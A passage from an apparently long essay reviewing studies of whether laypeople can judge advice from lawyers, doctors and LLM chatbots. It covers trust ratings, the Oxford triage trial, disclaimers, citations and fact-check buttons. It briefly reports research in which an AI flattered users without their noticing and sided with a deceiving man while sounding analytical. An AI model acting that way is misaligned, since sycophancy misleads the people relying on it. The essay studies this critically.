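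In another study, *Anatomy of Access*, model clients approached 294 legal advice providers with problems outside each provider's specialty, to see whether the provider would refer them to someone else or try to advise them anyway. A real client would find it hard to judge whether the provider should have referred them, because they may not know which specialty their problem belongs to.

The method works only for cases that an actor can keep up. Moorhead and colleagues left out welfare benefits and immigration because an adviser might have telephoned the government office and found that the client had no case there. In medicine, an actor can describe chest pain but can't produce an abnormal blood test. The method also suits a first appointment better than months of treatment. Someone must also decide the correct response in advance. Competent doctors would disagree about some problems, so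 fixing one answer would unfairly mark some of them wrong.

### What patients notice that records miss

Patients can still be good witnesses despite these findings, but much depends on what researchers ask them. Coulter's *Can patients assess the quality of health care?* (2006) is a commentary on *Patients' own assessments of quality of primary care compared with objective records* (Rao, Clarke and colleagues, 2006). She accepts that patients without clinical training can hardly rate a doctor's technical skill, and notes that even other doctors struggle to rate it reliably. But she argues that patients can report what happened. A survey can ask whether the doctor gave any information about a medicine's side effects, or whether a diabetic patient received a plan for managing the condition at home, instead of asking whether care was "good" or "excellent".

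Asking patients what happened during their care can help assess technical quality as well as manners. For example, a patient can report that nobody mentioned side effects, and medical guidance determines whether somebody should have. Coulter points out that Rao and colleagues had to search some clinical records by hand for information that a patient survey could have provided just as easily. Chang and colleagues found that patients' overall ratings were a poor guide to technical quality, but their measure of technical quality relied partly on patient interviews.

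Patients can often judge a doctor's interpersonal quality better than someone reading the chart can. The chart may record that the doctor "discussed risks" when the patient heard a hurried sentence at the door. Poor communication can affect health even if the doctor chose the right treatment, since a drug is unlikely to work if the patient doesn't understand how to take it. Fenton and colleagues cite research linking doctors' communication to how closely patients follow their recommendations. A patient who feels rushed may also leave out a symptom that would have changed the diagnosis.

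Patients can tell when an explanation confused them, but they are less reliable about whether they understood it, because they can misunderstand it and still feel confident. For example, a patient who stops taking antibiotics as soon as the fever goes, believing that this was the plan, may sincerely report that the doctor explained everything clearly.

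## How laypeople rate AI answers and which errors they miss

A patient can judge a doctor's manner over many visits, but someone reading an answer from an LLM has only the text. That makes laypeople's judgment easier to study, because researchers can have experts grade a set of answers, show the same answers to laypeople, and see whether their opinions agree with the grades. The results seem to conflict, partly because some researchers asked laypeople whether an answer was correct, while others asked only whether they trusted it or who they thought had written it.

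### Questions from an online health platform

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the health platform HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI LLM, answer them too. *NEJM AI* published their preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate. A "yes" counted for 3 points, a "maybe" for 2 and a "no" for 1. Answers with 10 points or more went into the high-accuracy group, and the other 44 percent went into the low-accuracy group. The low-accuracy group can therefore include answers that no physician called wrong, such as one that received three maybes and a yes, which scores 9.

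Shekar and colleagues then recruited 300 people online, 100 for each of three experiments. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the type of answer, which is about what random guessing would achieve. They rated their confidence at nearly 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, whether they were right or wrong.

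In the second experiment, participants rated the answers without being told who had written them. Apart from the first row, the ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Participants' opinion | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
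| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

In the first three rows, participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly above the doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors', and the small differences could have been due to chance. The high-accuracy answers scored a little better than the low-accuracy ones in every row, so laypeople may have noticed some difference in quality. But they still called 87 percent of the low-accuracy answers valid.

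An AI's answer may give a layperson little sign that it is wrong. For example, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. A doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help "but this is not guaranteed". A layperson who saw only GPT-3's answer would find it clear and suitably cautious.

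However, the comparison with doctors is less alarming than it looks. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors tend to post on health forums voluntarily and probably aim to be useful rather than thorough. One of the doctors' answers that Shekar and colleagues reproduce, about taping fingers for American football, is full of typing errors. Shekar and colleagues also didn't sort the doctors' answers by accuracy, so the AI answers were being compared with quick forum posts of unknown quality.

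The four physicians may also have graded too harshly because they knew they were grading an AI. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy.

GPT-3 is now several generations old, so we can't use its error rate to infer that of current models. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings about readers still apply because newer models also make things up. This seems reasonable to me, since readers don't learn more medicine when the model improves. But a better model's errors may be easier or harder to spot than GPT-3's, and we can't learn which from this experiment.

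### Legal advice from lawyers and ChatGPT

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on legal advice with 288 people in total, all living in the UK. The researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real ones from an online forum. Three lawyers and OpenAI's GPT-4o each wrote short answers.

In the first experiment, 100 participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Those who didn't know who had written it gave the LLM's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' answers 6.74. The preference was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, among those who knew the source. A second experiment with 78 new participants, none of whom knew the source, confirmed the preference, with averages of 7.08 for the LLM and 6.82 for the lawyers.

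The third experiment tested whether another 110 people could tell the two sources apart. They scored 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one randomly chosen answer of each kind, a participant had a 59 percent chance of rating the lawyer's answer as more likely to be the lawyer's.

That score doesn't measure whether people can spot bad advice. A reader might recognise every LLM answer by its style without knowing whether the law in it is right. Schneiders and colleagues did not check the accuracy of any of the advice, so they can't say whether participants preferred the worse answers.

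In at least one case, though, the choice of answer could have mattered. A homeowner was building a metal fence, and the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. The LLM cited two planning statutes and recommended complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right and no exception applies, a homeowner who followed the LLM's advice would give up a fence they were entitled to build. They would probably never discover the mistake, because complying would cause no visible problem.

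### Physicians and laypeople rate newer models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent LLMs: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their makers have since released newer ones. Each model answered 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

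| Rating | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: gives clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: easy to understand | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

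In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, laypeople saw differences between the models, but these barely affected how much they trusted them. The best and worst models were only 0.15 apart on trust. Yet laypeople noticed which model gave them clear steps to take, and they ranked the models in the same order as the physicians did for accuracy. They also found the most accurate model the hardest to understand. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that physicians distinguished between the models while laypeople rated them all about equally well, which is true of trust but not of these other judgments.

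People usually have to decide whether to believe one particular answer, so it matters more whether laypeople trusted the better answers from the same model. They did for Gemini, where the correlation between laypeople's trust and physicians' accuracy ratings was 0.47. The correlation was 0.12 for Claude and almost zero (0.03) for GPT-5.

These correlations are rough. Both panels had a reliability of about 0.5, where 1 would mean that a new panel of the same size would give the same average ratings. With raters this inconsistent, the highest correlation we could expect is about 0.5, even if both groups were responding to the same quality. Gemini's correlation is close to that maximum. But Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 such correlations from only 30 questions per model, and a couple would look significant by chance.

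### A survey in which people noticed wrong advice

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, got a more encouraging result. They had an AI tool write 15 short chatbot conversations about five health problems, with two accurate answers and one inaccurate one for each problem. In August 2025, 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, read all 15 and said how far they agreed with statements such as "I think the advice is accurate".

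The table counts any degree of disagreement as rejecting the advice and any degree of agreement as accepting it. The last two rows pool all the judgments, 575 of inaccurate advice and 1,150 of accurate advice.

| Advice | Rejected | Neutral | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate: chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Inaccurate: rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Inaccurate: headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 23% | 36% |
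| Inaccurate: heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Inaccurate: child with high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| All inaccurate advice | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| All accurate advice | 14% | 11% | 75% |

Participants rejected more than half of the inaccurate advice, and on average they were reluctant to follow any of the five inaccurate answers. Their trust in the advice was not significantly associated with their age, previous use of chatbots or confidence in understanding health information.

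Denecke and Gabarron decided for themselves which advice was accurate, based on what they call standard medical knowledge. They did not compare the answers with clinical guidelines, and no clinician checked them. They also didn't ask the 115 participants about their education or profession, so some may have had medical training.

### What a layperson's verdict is worth

How much protection a reader's own judgment offers depends on both these rates and how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and people judge them as the participants in this survey did.

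| | Rejected | Neutral | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong answers | 58 | 19 | 23 |
| 900 right answers | 122 | 101 | 677 |

People accept 700 answers, of which 23, or about 3 percent, are wrong. If they accepted every answer, 10 percent would be wrong, so they catch most of the errors. But they also reject 180 answers, about two thirds of which are right.

Compared with believing every answer, laypeople accept 77 fewer wrong answers but also 223 fewer right ones. Their doubt is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least three times as much harm as a right answer does good, or if they merely go to a doctor who gives them the same advice. It is not worthwhile if they ignore a correct warning to go to hospital.

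As chatbots improve, a layperson's rejection of an answer becomes weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, people would reject about 6 of them along with 134 right ones, so about 96 percent of the rejected answers would be right. A developer who treated every rejection as an error would mostly be changing right answers.

The result looks much worse with the figures from the HealthTap experiment, in which participants called 95 percent of high-accuracy answers and 87 percent of low-accuracy answers valid. If one answer in ten had low accuracy, such readers would accept 942 of the 1,000 answers, and about 9 percent of those would have low accuracy, compared with 10 percent if they accepted everything. Their judgment would hardly help.

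### Why the studies disagree

Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of error. GPT-3 made its mistakes while answering real questions, whereas Denecke and Gabarron asked for inaccurate answers, some of which were crude. The inaccurate advice for heartburn was to "just ignore it" because heartburn "is never dangerous". Most people know to distrust the word "never", and 77 percent of participants rejected the advice. For a headache with disturbed vision, the inaccurate answer was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and the advice was to rest and drink more water. A sensible friend might say the same, and only 42 percent rejected it.

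Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people spot bad advice more easily when a problem is widely known to be dangerous, such as chest pain or fever in a child. Their figures don't support this well. Participants were good at rejecting the inaccurate fever answer, but they did best on heartburn, and chest pain was one of the two problems they did worst on. The results seem to fit better with how wrong each answer sounded, though five answers are too few to settle it.

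The order of the survey also made the task easier. Every participant saw the conversations in the same order, and each inaccurate answer came immediately after an accurate one about the same problem. Someone who had just read good advice about chest pain could compare it with the bad advice that followed. Participants could also go back and change their earlier responses. A person who asks a chatbot about their own chest pain gets one answer and has nothing to compare it with.

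The question format probably matters less. Participants in the HealthTap experiment had to say yes or no when asked whether an answer was valid, so people who were unsure may have said yes. But even if everyone who was neutral about the inaccurate advice in Denecke and Gabarron's survey had accepted it, acceptance would have risen only from 23 to 42 percent, still far below 87 percent.

Asking people to judge an answer may make them more careful. A news report, *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026), describes experiments in which 1,372 participants could draw on an AI's reasoning when making decisions. They accepted faulty reasoning 73 percent of the time and overruled it only 20 percent of the time. With a 30-second timer, they were 12 percentage points less likely to correct it. We can't compare the 20 percent directly with the 58 percent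 in the medical survey because the tasks were different. Still, most people who consult a chatbot want to solve a problem and haven't been asked to look for mistakes.

### Fluency, completeness, technical language and confidence

If laypeople can't check the content of an answer, they have to rely on other features of the text, such as how easily it reads. In the HealthTap experiment, participants said they understood the AI's answers better than the doctors', and the low-accuracy answers almost as well as the high-accuracy ones. The answers did not differ significantly in length or in a standard readability score, but the score may not reflect the typing errors and clipped sentences that make a forum post tiring to read.

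Ease of reading is a poor guide to accuracy and may even mislead. In the comparison by Afolabi and colleagues, laypeople found GPT-5's answers somewhat harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete, with correlations of about −0.37 and −0.38. Good advice about a complicated problem often includes exceptions and conditions, which make it harder to read.

Completeness is harder for laypeople to judge because they rarely notice omissions. This may be why they found the three models' answers about equally trustworthy even though physicians saw large differences in completeness.

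The evidence on technical language is less clear. GPT-4o's legal answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but harder to read. They scored 72 on a readability scale where 60 counts as "very difficult", while the lawyers' answers scored 57. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they didn't test this. The HealthTap experiment seems to count against it, because people there preferred the answers they found easier to understand. Perhaps readers like text that sounds expert as long as they can follow it.

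Academic wording can also hide that a chatbot is only telling people what they want to hear. Stanford University (2026) describes research in which users failed to notice that an AI was being too agreeable. One reason may be that the models rarely told users directly that they were right. When asked about a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model called his actions "unconventional" and credited him with wanting to understand the relationship. A user might read this as analysis and not notice that the model had sided with the man.

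Denecke and Gabarron found that a confident or tentative tone made little difference, although confidence is the cue that people worry about most. They had labelled eight of their answers as confident and seven as tentative, and asked participants to rate how confident the chatbot sounded from 1 to 7. Their results show a clear pattern when averaged by tone and accuracy.

| | Accurate advice | Inaccurate advice |
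|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Tentative wording | 5.3 | 4.1 |

Participants hardly responded to the wording. They thought the chatbot sounded more confident when its advice was accurate, however it was phrased. One explanation is that people who already believe an answer tend to hear it as confident, so someone who says they trusted an answer because "it sounded confident" may have cause and effect reversed. But Denecke and Gabarron did not check that readers could tell the tentative answers from the confident ones, and some participants wrote that words such as "probably" and "maybe" made them trust the advice less.

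Telling people the source of an answer can also change how much they trust it, but this doesn't always protect them from inaccurate answers. In the third HealthTap experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants at random that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by an AI. The "doctor" label increased trust in high-accuracy AI answers but had no significant effect on trust in low-accuracy ones. The "AI" label didn't make people noticeably more suspicious of low-accuracy answers.

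### Giving an answer instead of saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that people rarely say "I don't know" when an AI has offered an answer, even if they can't judge it. They chose questions that the AI would get wrong, to separate the effect of having AI advice from that of having good advice. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44 percent without AI to 3 percent with it. Accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent, while confidence rose from 30 to 76 percent.

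The fall in accuracy isn't surprising, since the AI's advice was wrong by design. Participants also almost stopped saying "I don't know", which is more worrying because they had learned nothing that should have made them surer. This happened whether they had asked for the advice or the experimenters had displayed it unasked. When participants earned money for correct answers and lost it for wrong ones, they relied on the AI less and said "I don't know" more often, but still far less often than people who had no AI.

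The questions were about trivia, however. ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident* reports that they included visual details from films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. People may be more careful about a lump or a court summons, where a mistake could do them far more harm than one in an experiment. They may also be more eager for an answer. Someone who can't remember a uniform knows what remembering it would feel like, but a tenant who has never read a housing statute may not realise how much there is to know.

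## Choosing and checking an AI's suggestions

The people in the rating studies judged finished answers to somebody else's question. Someone who is ill at home has to describe the problem, read a reply that may suggest several explanations, settle on one and decide whether to see a doctor. A University of Oxford trial followed people through all of these steps.

### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

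*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 adults in the UK received medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios. One described a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out with friends, and another described a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath (University of Oxford, 2026).

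Participants imagined they were the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that had led to their choice. The three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, supplied the list of relevant conditions, and participants passed the conditions part if they named at least one condition on that list.

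Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups used an LLM, with one group each using OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Most participants did two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

The LLM users did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action. Overall, 43 percent of responses were right, compared with the 20 percent expected from random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The LLM users were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of LLM users named one, about 47 percent of the control group did. The control group could use a method they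 already knew, which may explain some of this gap.

### Where users lost the right condition

Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the LLMs and searched the participants' conversations for every condition the LLM had mentioned. This shows how often a relevant condition was still present after each step.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
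| The LLM's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The LLM's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

For GPT-4o, the success rate fell by 29 percentage points between the direct test and the conversation, and by at least another 31 between the conversation and the final answer. For Command R+, the second drop was more than twice as large as the first.

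The second step matters most for credence goods, because by then the LLM had already suggested a relevant condition. It suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were on the doctors' list. Participants' final lists were shorter, averaging 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were on the doctors' list.

For every 100 conditions the LLMs suggested, participants listed about 60. If they had picked those 60 at random from the suggestions, about 20 would have been correct. Their actual lists contained about 23 correct conditions. Someone who could tell good suggestions from bad would have kept all 34 correct ones.

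People choose so badly because picking the right suggestion can require knowledge they don't have. Suppose an LLM replies that a severe headache could be a migraine, dehydration or bleeding around the brain. The user can pick the right one only by knowing that a headache which reaches full force within seconds points towards bleeding, and somebody who knew that would have had little need for the list. Each item on the list is a real cause of headaches, unlike the cruder errors in Denecke and Gabarron's survey.

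However, the comparison between 34.0 and 38.7 percent isn't a pure test of how well participants chose among the AI's suggestions. They could also list conditions they had thought of themselves. They were reporting what had led to their decision, so someone who had already decided to go to hospital might not have listed every possibility. They were paid £2.25 and weren't ill. And a suggestion missing from the doctors' list may still have been sensible to consider.

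Participants who simply followed the LLM's advice wouldn't have been safe either. When given the full scenario, GPT-4o recommended the right course of action in only 64.7 percent of cases, Command R+ in 55.5 percent and Llama 3 in 48.8 percent.

### What users left out

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a preprint about LLMs in medicine, explains the Oxford result differently: "The knowledge had not changed; the input had." On this reading, the LLMs did badly because patients left out details they didn't know were important.

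The transcripts partly support this. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them, one for each combination of LLM and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms, which a doctor would have asked about. But missing information can explain only the first loss in the table, not why participants left out a relevant condition that the LLM had named despite the gaps.

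The two failures also need different remedies. An LLM that asked better questions would name the right condition more often, but a user who can't tell which of three suggestions is right would still have to guess. An LLM that ranked its suggestions by likelihood and gave its reasons might help the user choose.

Some of the errors would have been hard for any user to catch. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. One reply correctly recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room. Each participant saw only one of these replies. In other conversations, the LLM gave too much weight to an incidental detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, or gave someone in the UK the Australian emergency number, which a British user has a fair chance of noticing is wrong.

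Participants did sometimes check the LLM's suggestions. A few steered the conversation away from a mistake. One apparently held back a symptom and later used it to test the suggestions. This is a clever check because a condition becomes more plausible if it would also explain a symptom the LLM wasn't told about, but the LLM has less information to work with in the meantime. Others relied on how the LLM sounded, and one explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

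### Whether newer models would change the result

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three LLMs are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

Their other results suggest that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well people will do with an LLM. They tested the LLMs on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions as in the scenarios. In several cases, an LLM scored above 80 percent on the questions while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it got the matching scenario right. They also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, which named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than the humans did, and struggled with different scenarios. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients would therefore have missed most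 of the problem.

Still, a better LLM could help people even if they got no better at choosing among its suggestions. If 80 percent of the suggestions were right instead of 34 percent, a user who picked one at random would usually pick a right one. The trial can't show how much newer models have improved in this respect.

### Disclaimers and stated uncertainty

If people can't judge a chatbot's answer unaided, the chatbot could remind them to have it checked. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, seven of the 15 answers contained a disclaimer, such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose", and participants said whether they would seek a second opinion.

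The disclaimers made no consistent difference, and people seem to have responded to the advice itself. For answers with a disclaimer, the share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50 percent, for accurate advice about a rash, to 89 percent, for the inaccurate claim that heartburn is never dangerous. About 88 percent also wanted a second opinion after the inaccurate answers about chest pain and a rash, which had no disclaimer.

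These figures are rough. Denecke and Gabarron put the lowest share for an answer without a disclaimer at 41 percent. But they also report that at most 21 percent were neutral about any of these answers and at most 16 percent disagreed, so the lowest share should be at least 63 percent. The wording of the disclaimers also varied, and participants were only predicting what they would do.

A standard disclaimer that appears under every answer can't help people tell the right answers from the wrong ones. At best, it makes them a little more cautious about everything. Denecke and Gabarron prefer warnings tied to the symptom, such as an answer saying that chest pain could be a heart attack and telling the user to call emergency services. Such a warning is more useful because it tells people what to do, but it is also medical advice, and the chatbot can get it wrong. Denecke and Gabarron also cite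 recent work showing that many commercial chatbots have dropped medical disclaimers altogether.

Unlike a disclaimer, a statement of how sure the chatbot is can differ from one answer to the next, so it could help people decide which answers to trust. Cautious wording made little difference in the survey, so Denecke and Gabarron suggest probability ranges or a visual confidence meter instead, though they tested neither.

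A confidence meter helps only if it reads lower when the answer is wrong. Mahmud Omar, who studies medical misinformation in LLMs at Mount Sinai, doubts that LLMs can do this. He told Live Science, in *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, that an unsure doctor hedges or orders another test, while an LLM gives wrong answers as confidently as right ones. This is his opinion rather than a measurement.

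People may also misread an AI's honest "not sure". *Fact-checking information generated by a large language model* (2023), a preprint later retitled *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested the effect of ChatGPT 3.5's fact-checks on 2,159 Americans, who saw 40 political headlines, half of them false. The fact-checks made people more likely to believe dubious headlines when the LLM was unsure about them. Perhaps they took "unsure" to mean that the story might well be true. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and political headlines are not medical advice, but people may still interpret expressions of doubt in much the same way.

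Even when a perfectly accurate confidence meter shows that an answer is 70 percent likely to be right, the user doesn't know whether it is one of the three in ten that are wrong. But the user does know that it may be worth paying someone to check.

### Doctors who read the sources

Citations offer more than a warning because the user can check whether the source supports the answer. But they are often faulty. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports that none of five popular chatbots tested in February 2025 gave a fully accurate list of references. A layperson may also not understand a real source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested citations under much better conditions, giving medically trained readers passages from real guidelines and a textbook.

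Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, three of them still in specialist training, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and has an LLM answer from what it finds. CORA's answer came with the passages it cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. CORA's wrong answers were the LLM's own errors, not planted ones, and the invitation to the study did not mention that some answers would be wrong.

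CORA helped overall, raising the physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. In 110 of the 736 decisions, they replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and in 23 they did the reverse.

Reading the sources also helped physicians tell right answers from wrong ones. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. When at least two of them found support for CORA's answer, it was right 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent otherwise. But these percentages imply that CORA got 24 of the questions wrong, and that at least two physicians found support for 11 of those wrong answers.

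Those were dangerous errors. The table covers the decisions in which CORA's advice could have changed the result for better or worse.

| | Physician saw support in a citation | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

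Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but when they thought they saw support, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues point out that no source could have supported these answers, since they were wrong. They think the physicians mistook passages on the right topic for evidence. For example, a passage may describe the right disease and mention the right drug without saying that this drug is the best treatment for this patient.

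The bottom row rests on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which citations looked convincing. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer persuasive may have been readier to see support for it. They had instructions to keep the two judgments separate, but that is hard. The study had no group that saw answers without citations and no group that only got a second chance to think, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the sources.

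The physicians gained far more than they lost, so the study doesn't justify hiding sources from doctors. But it gives reason to worry about laypeople, who face the same task without the training. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts said they trusted an LLM's answers more when the answers came with citations, even though the researchers had picked the citations at random.

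### A button for checking the facts

Another approach is to do the checking for people and give them only the result. Liao and Sundar tried this in *Chat but Verify*, an online experiment with 477 adults who believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. The Russian newspaper Век reports that the assistant was called Aida and that everyone saw essentially the same scripted conversation (*Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье*, 2026). Aida gave false health information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to McVerry (*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 2026).

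Half of the design concerned Aida's manner. The more conversational version greeted people, made small talk, remembered what they had told it and displayed its replies letter by letter. People trusted this version more. Век reports that this was because it seemed less mechanical, though people did not think it was more accurate or objective.

The other half concerned checking, with four versions:

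- no way to check
- a cue that offered no actual check, which McVerry describes as a small warning icon and Век as a button that didn't work
- a button that participants had to click before they could continue
- a button that they could click or ignore

The cue alone made almost no difference, much like the disclaimers in Denecke and Gabarron's survey. People who clicked a working button and saw the result found the information less credible and trusted Aida less. According to Век, 61 of the 122 people who were free to choose went on without checking, although the check took one click and they were reading about their health.

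Those who chose to click may have been more suspicious from the start, so the check may not explain all of their lower trust. The compulsory button avoids this problem because the people who had to use it were chosen at random. A company could also make every user click, though people who ask a chatbot several questions a day might soon click without reading.

Aida's information was always false, so the experiment did not test whether the check also helps people recognize true information. A button that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. In the headline experiment, where half of the headlines were true, fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 lowered people's trust in true headlines that the model had wrongly labelled false.

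Liao and Sundar could also build a reliable button because they had written the false claims themselves. A real user's question has no prepared answer, so the check itself could be wrong.

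## What later results reveal about the advice

Later results are a poor way to judge advice about common illnesses, because most people get better whatever anyone tells them. If someone couldn't check the advice to stay at home with a cough when they received it, the cough clearing up does little to show that the advice was sound.

### What one recovery is worth

Suppose that 95 percent of people with a certain illness recover after good advice and 90 percent recover after bad advice. A recipient who thought the advice equally likely to be good or bad follows it and recovers. If 1,000 people followed good advice and 1,000 followed bad advice, 950 of the first group and 900 of the second would recover. About 51 percent of those who recovered would have had good advice, so the recipient should be only about one percentage point more confident than before that the advice was good.

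Staying ill is more informative than recovering. It happens to 50 people with good advice and 100 with bad, so someone who stays ill should lower their estimate of the chance that the advice was good from 50 to 33 percent. But only 150 of the 2,000 people stay ill, and a third of them would be wrong to blame the advice.

Repeated use helps people judge a chatbot's medical advice, but only slowly. If the advice were either always good or always bad, a user would need 41 recoveries in a row to become 90 percent sure that it was good. A single illness that didn't clear up would offset the evidence from about 13 recoveries. The company will probably have replaced the model before anyone has been ill that often.

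### What people infer about an adviser

Real recipients don't know the two recovery rates, and they may not reason well even when they have all the numbers. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) tested this in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* with 307 people, mostly students, at the Toulouse School of Economics. Participants guessed the colour of a ball that a computer had drawn from a jar of ten. They knew that six of the balls (seven for some participants) were green and the rest were blue. A robot on the screen then recommended a colour. Half the robots were always right, and the rest were defective and right only half the time.

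Each robot advised on two separate draws. The first advice was free and the second cost 5 points, while a correct guess earned 500. Participants decided whether to buy the second without knowing whether the first was right, so they could judge the robot only by whether it had named the more likely colour.

With seven green balls, the robot's advice is a better clue than a recovery. A perfect robot says "blue" 30 percent of the time and a defective one 50 percent. After hearing "blue", a participant should estimate the chance that the robot is perfect as 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5), or about 38 percent. After "green", the estimate should be 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5), or 58 percent. A second piece of advice is worth about 46 points after "green" and nothing after "blue".

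Participants bought the second piece about equally often in both cases. When Bregolin and colleagues asked 99 of them how likely the robot was to be perfect, the average answers in the seven-ball version differed by about 5 percentage points instead of 21. About half didn't change their opinion of the robot at all. Yet participants used the advice when they guessed, so they drew conclusions from it about the ball but hardly any about the adviser.

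The experiment can't show whether people stop buying from an adviser once they know it is bad, because participants learned each robot's quality only after their last chance to buy from it, and the next round brought a new robot. The 2011 laboratory market is better evidence, since customers there were less likely to trade again after being undertreated. Bregolin and colleagues did find a related mistake among participants who sometimes bought advice and sometimes didn't. They tended to repeat their last choice if their last guess had been right, although the new robot had nothing to do with the old one. Someone who recovers after asking a chatbot may likewise go back to it, even though the recovery is poor evidence that its advice was good.

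### Comparing hundreds of recipients

A clinic or company that links advice to outcomes can learn what one recipient can't. To tell recovery rates of 95 and 90 percent apart, it needs about 430 people in each group:

n = 7.85 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 432

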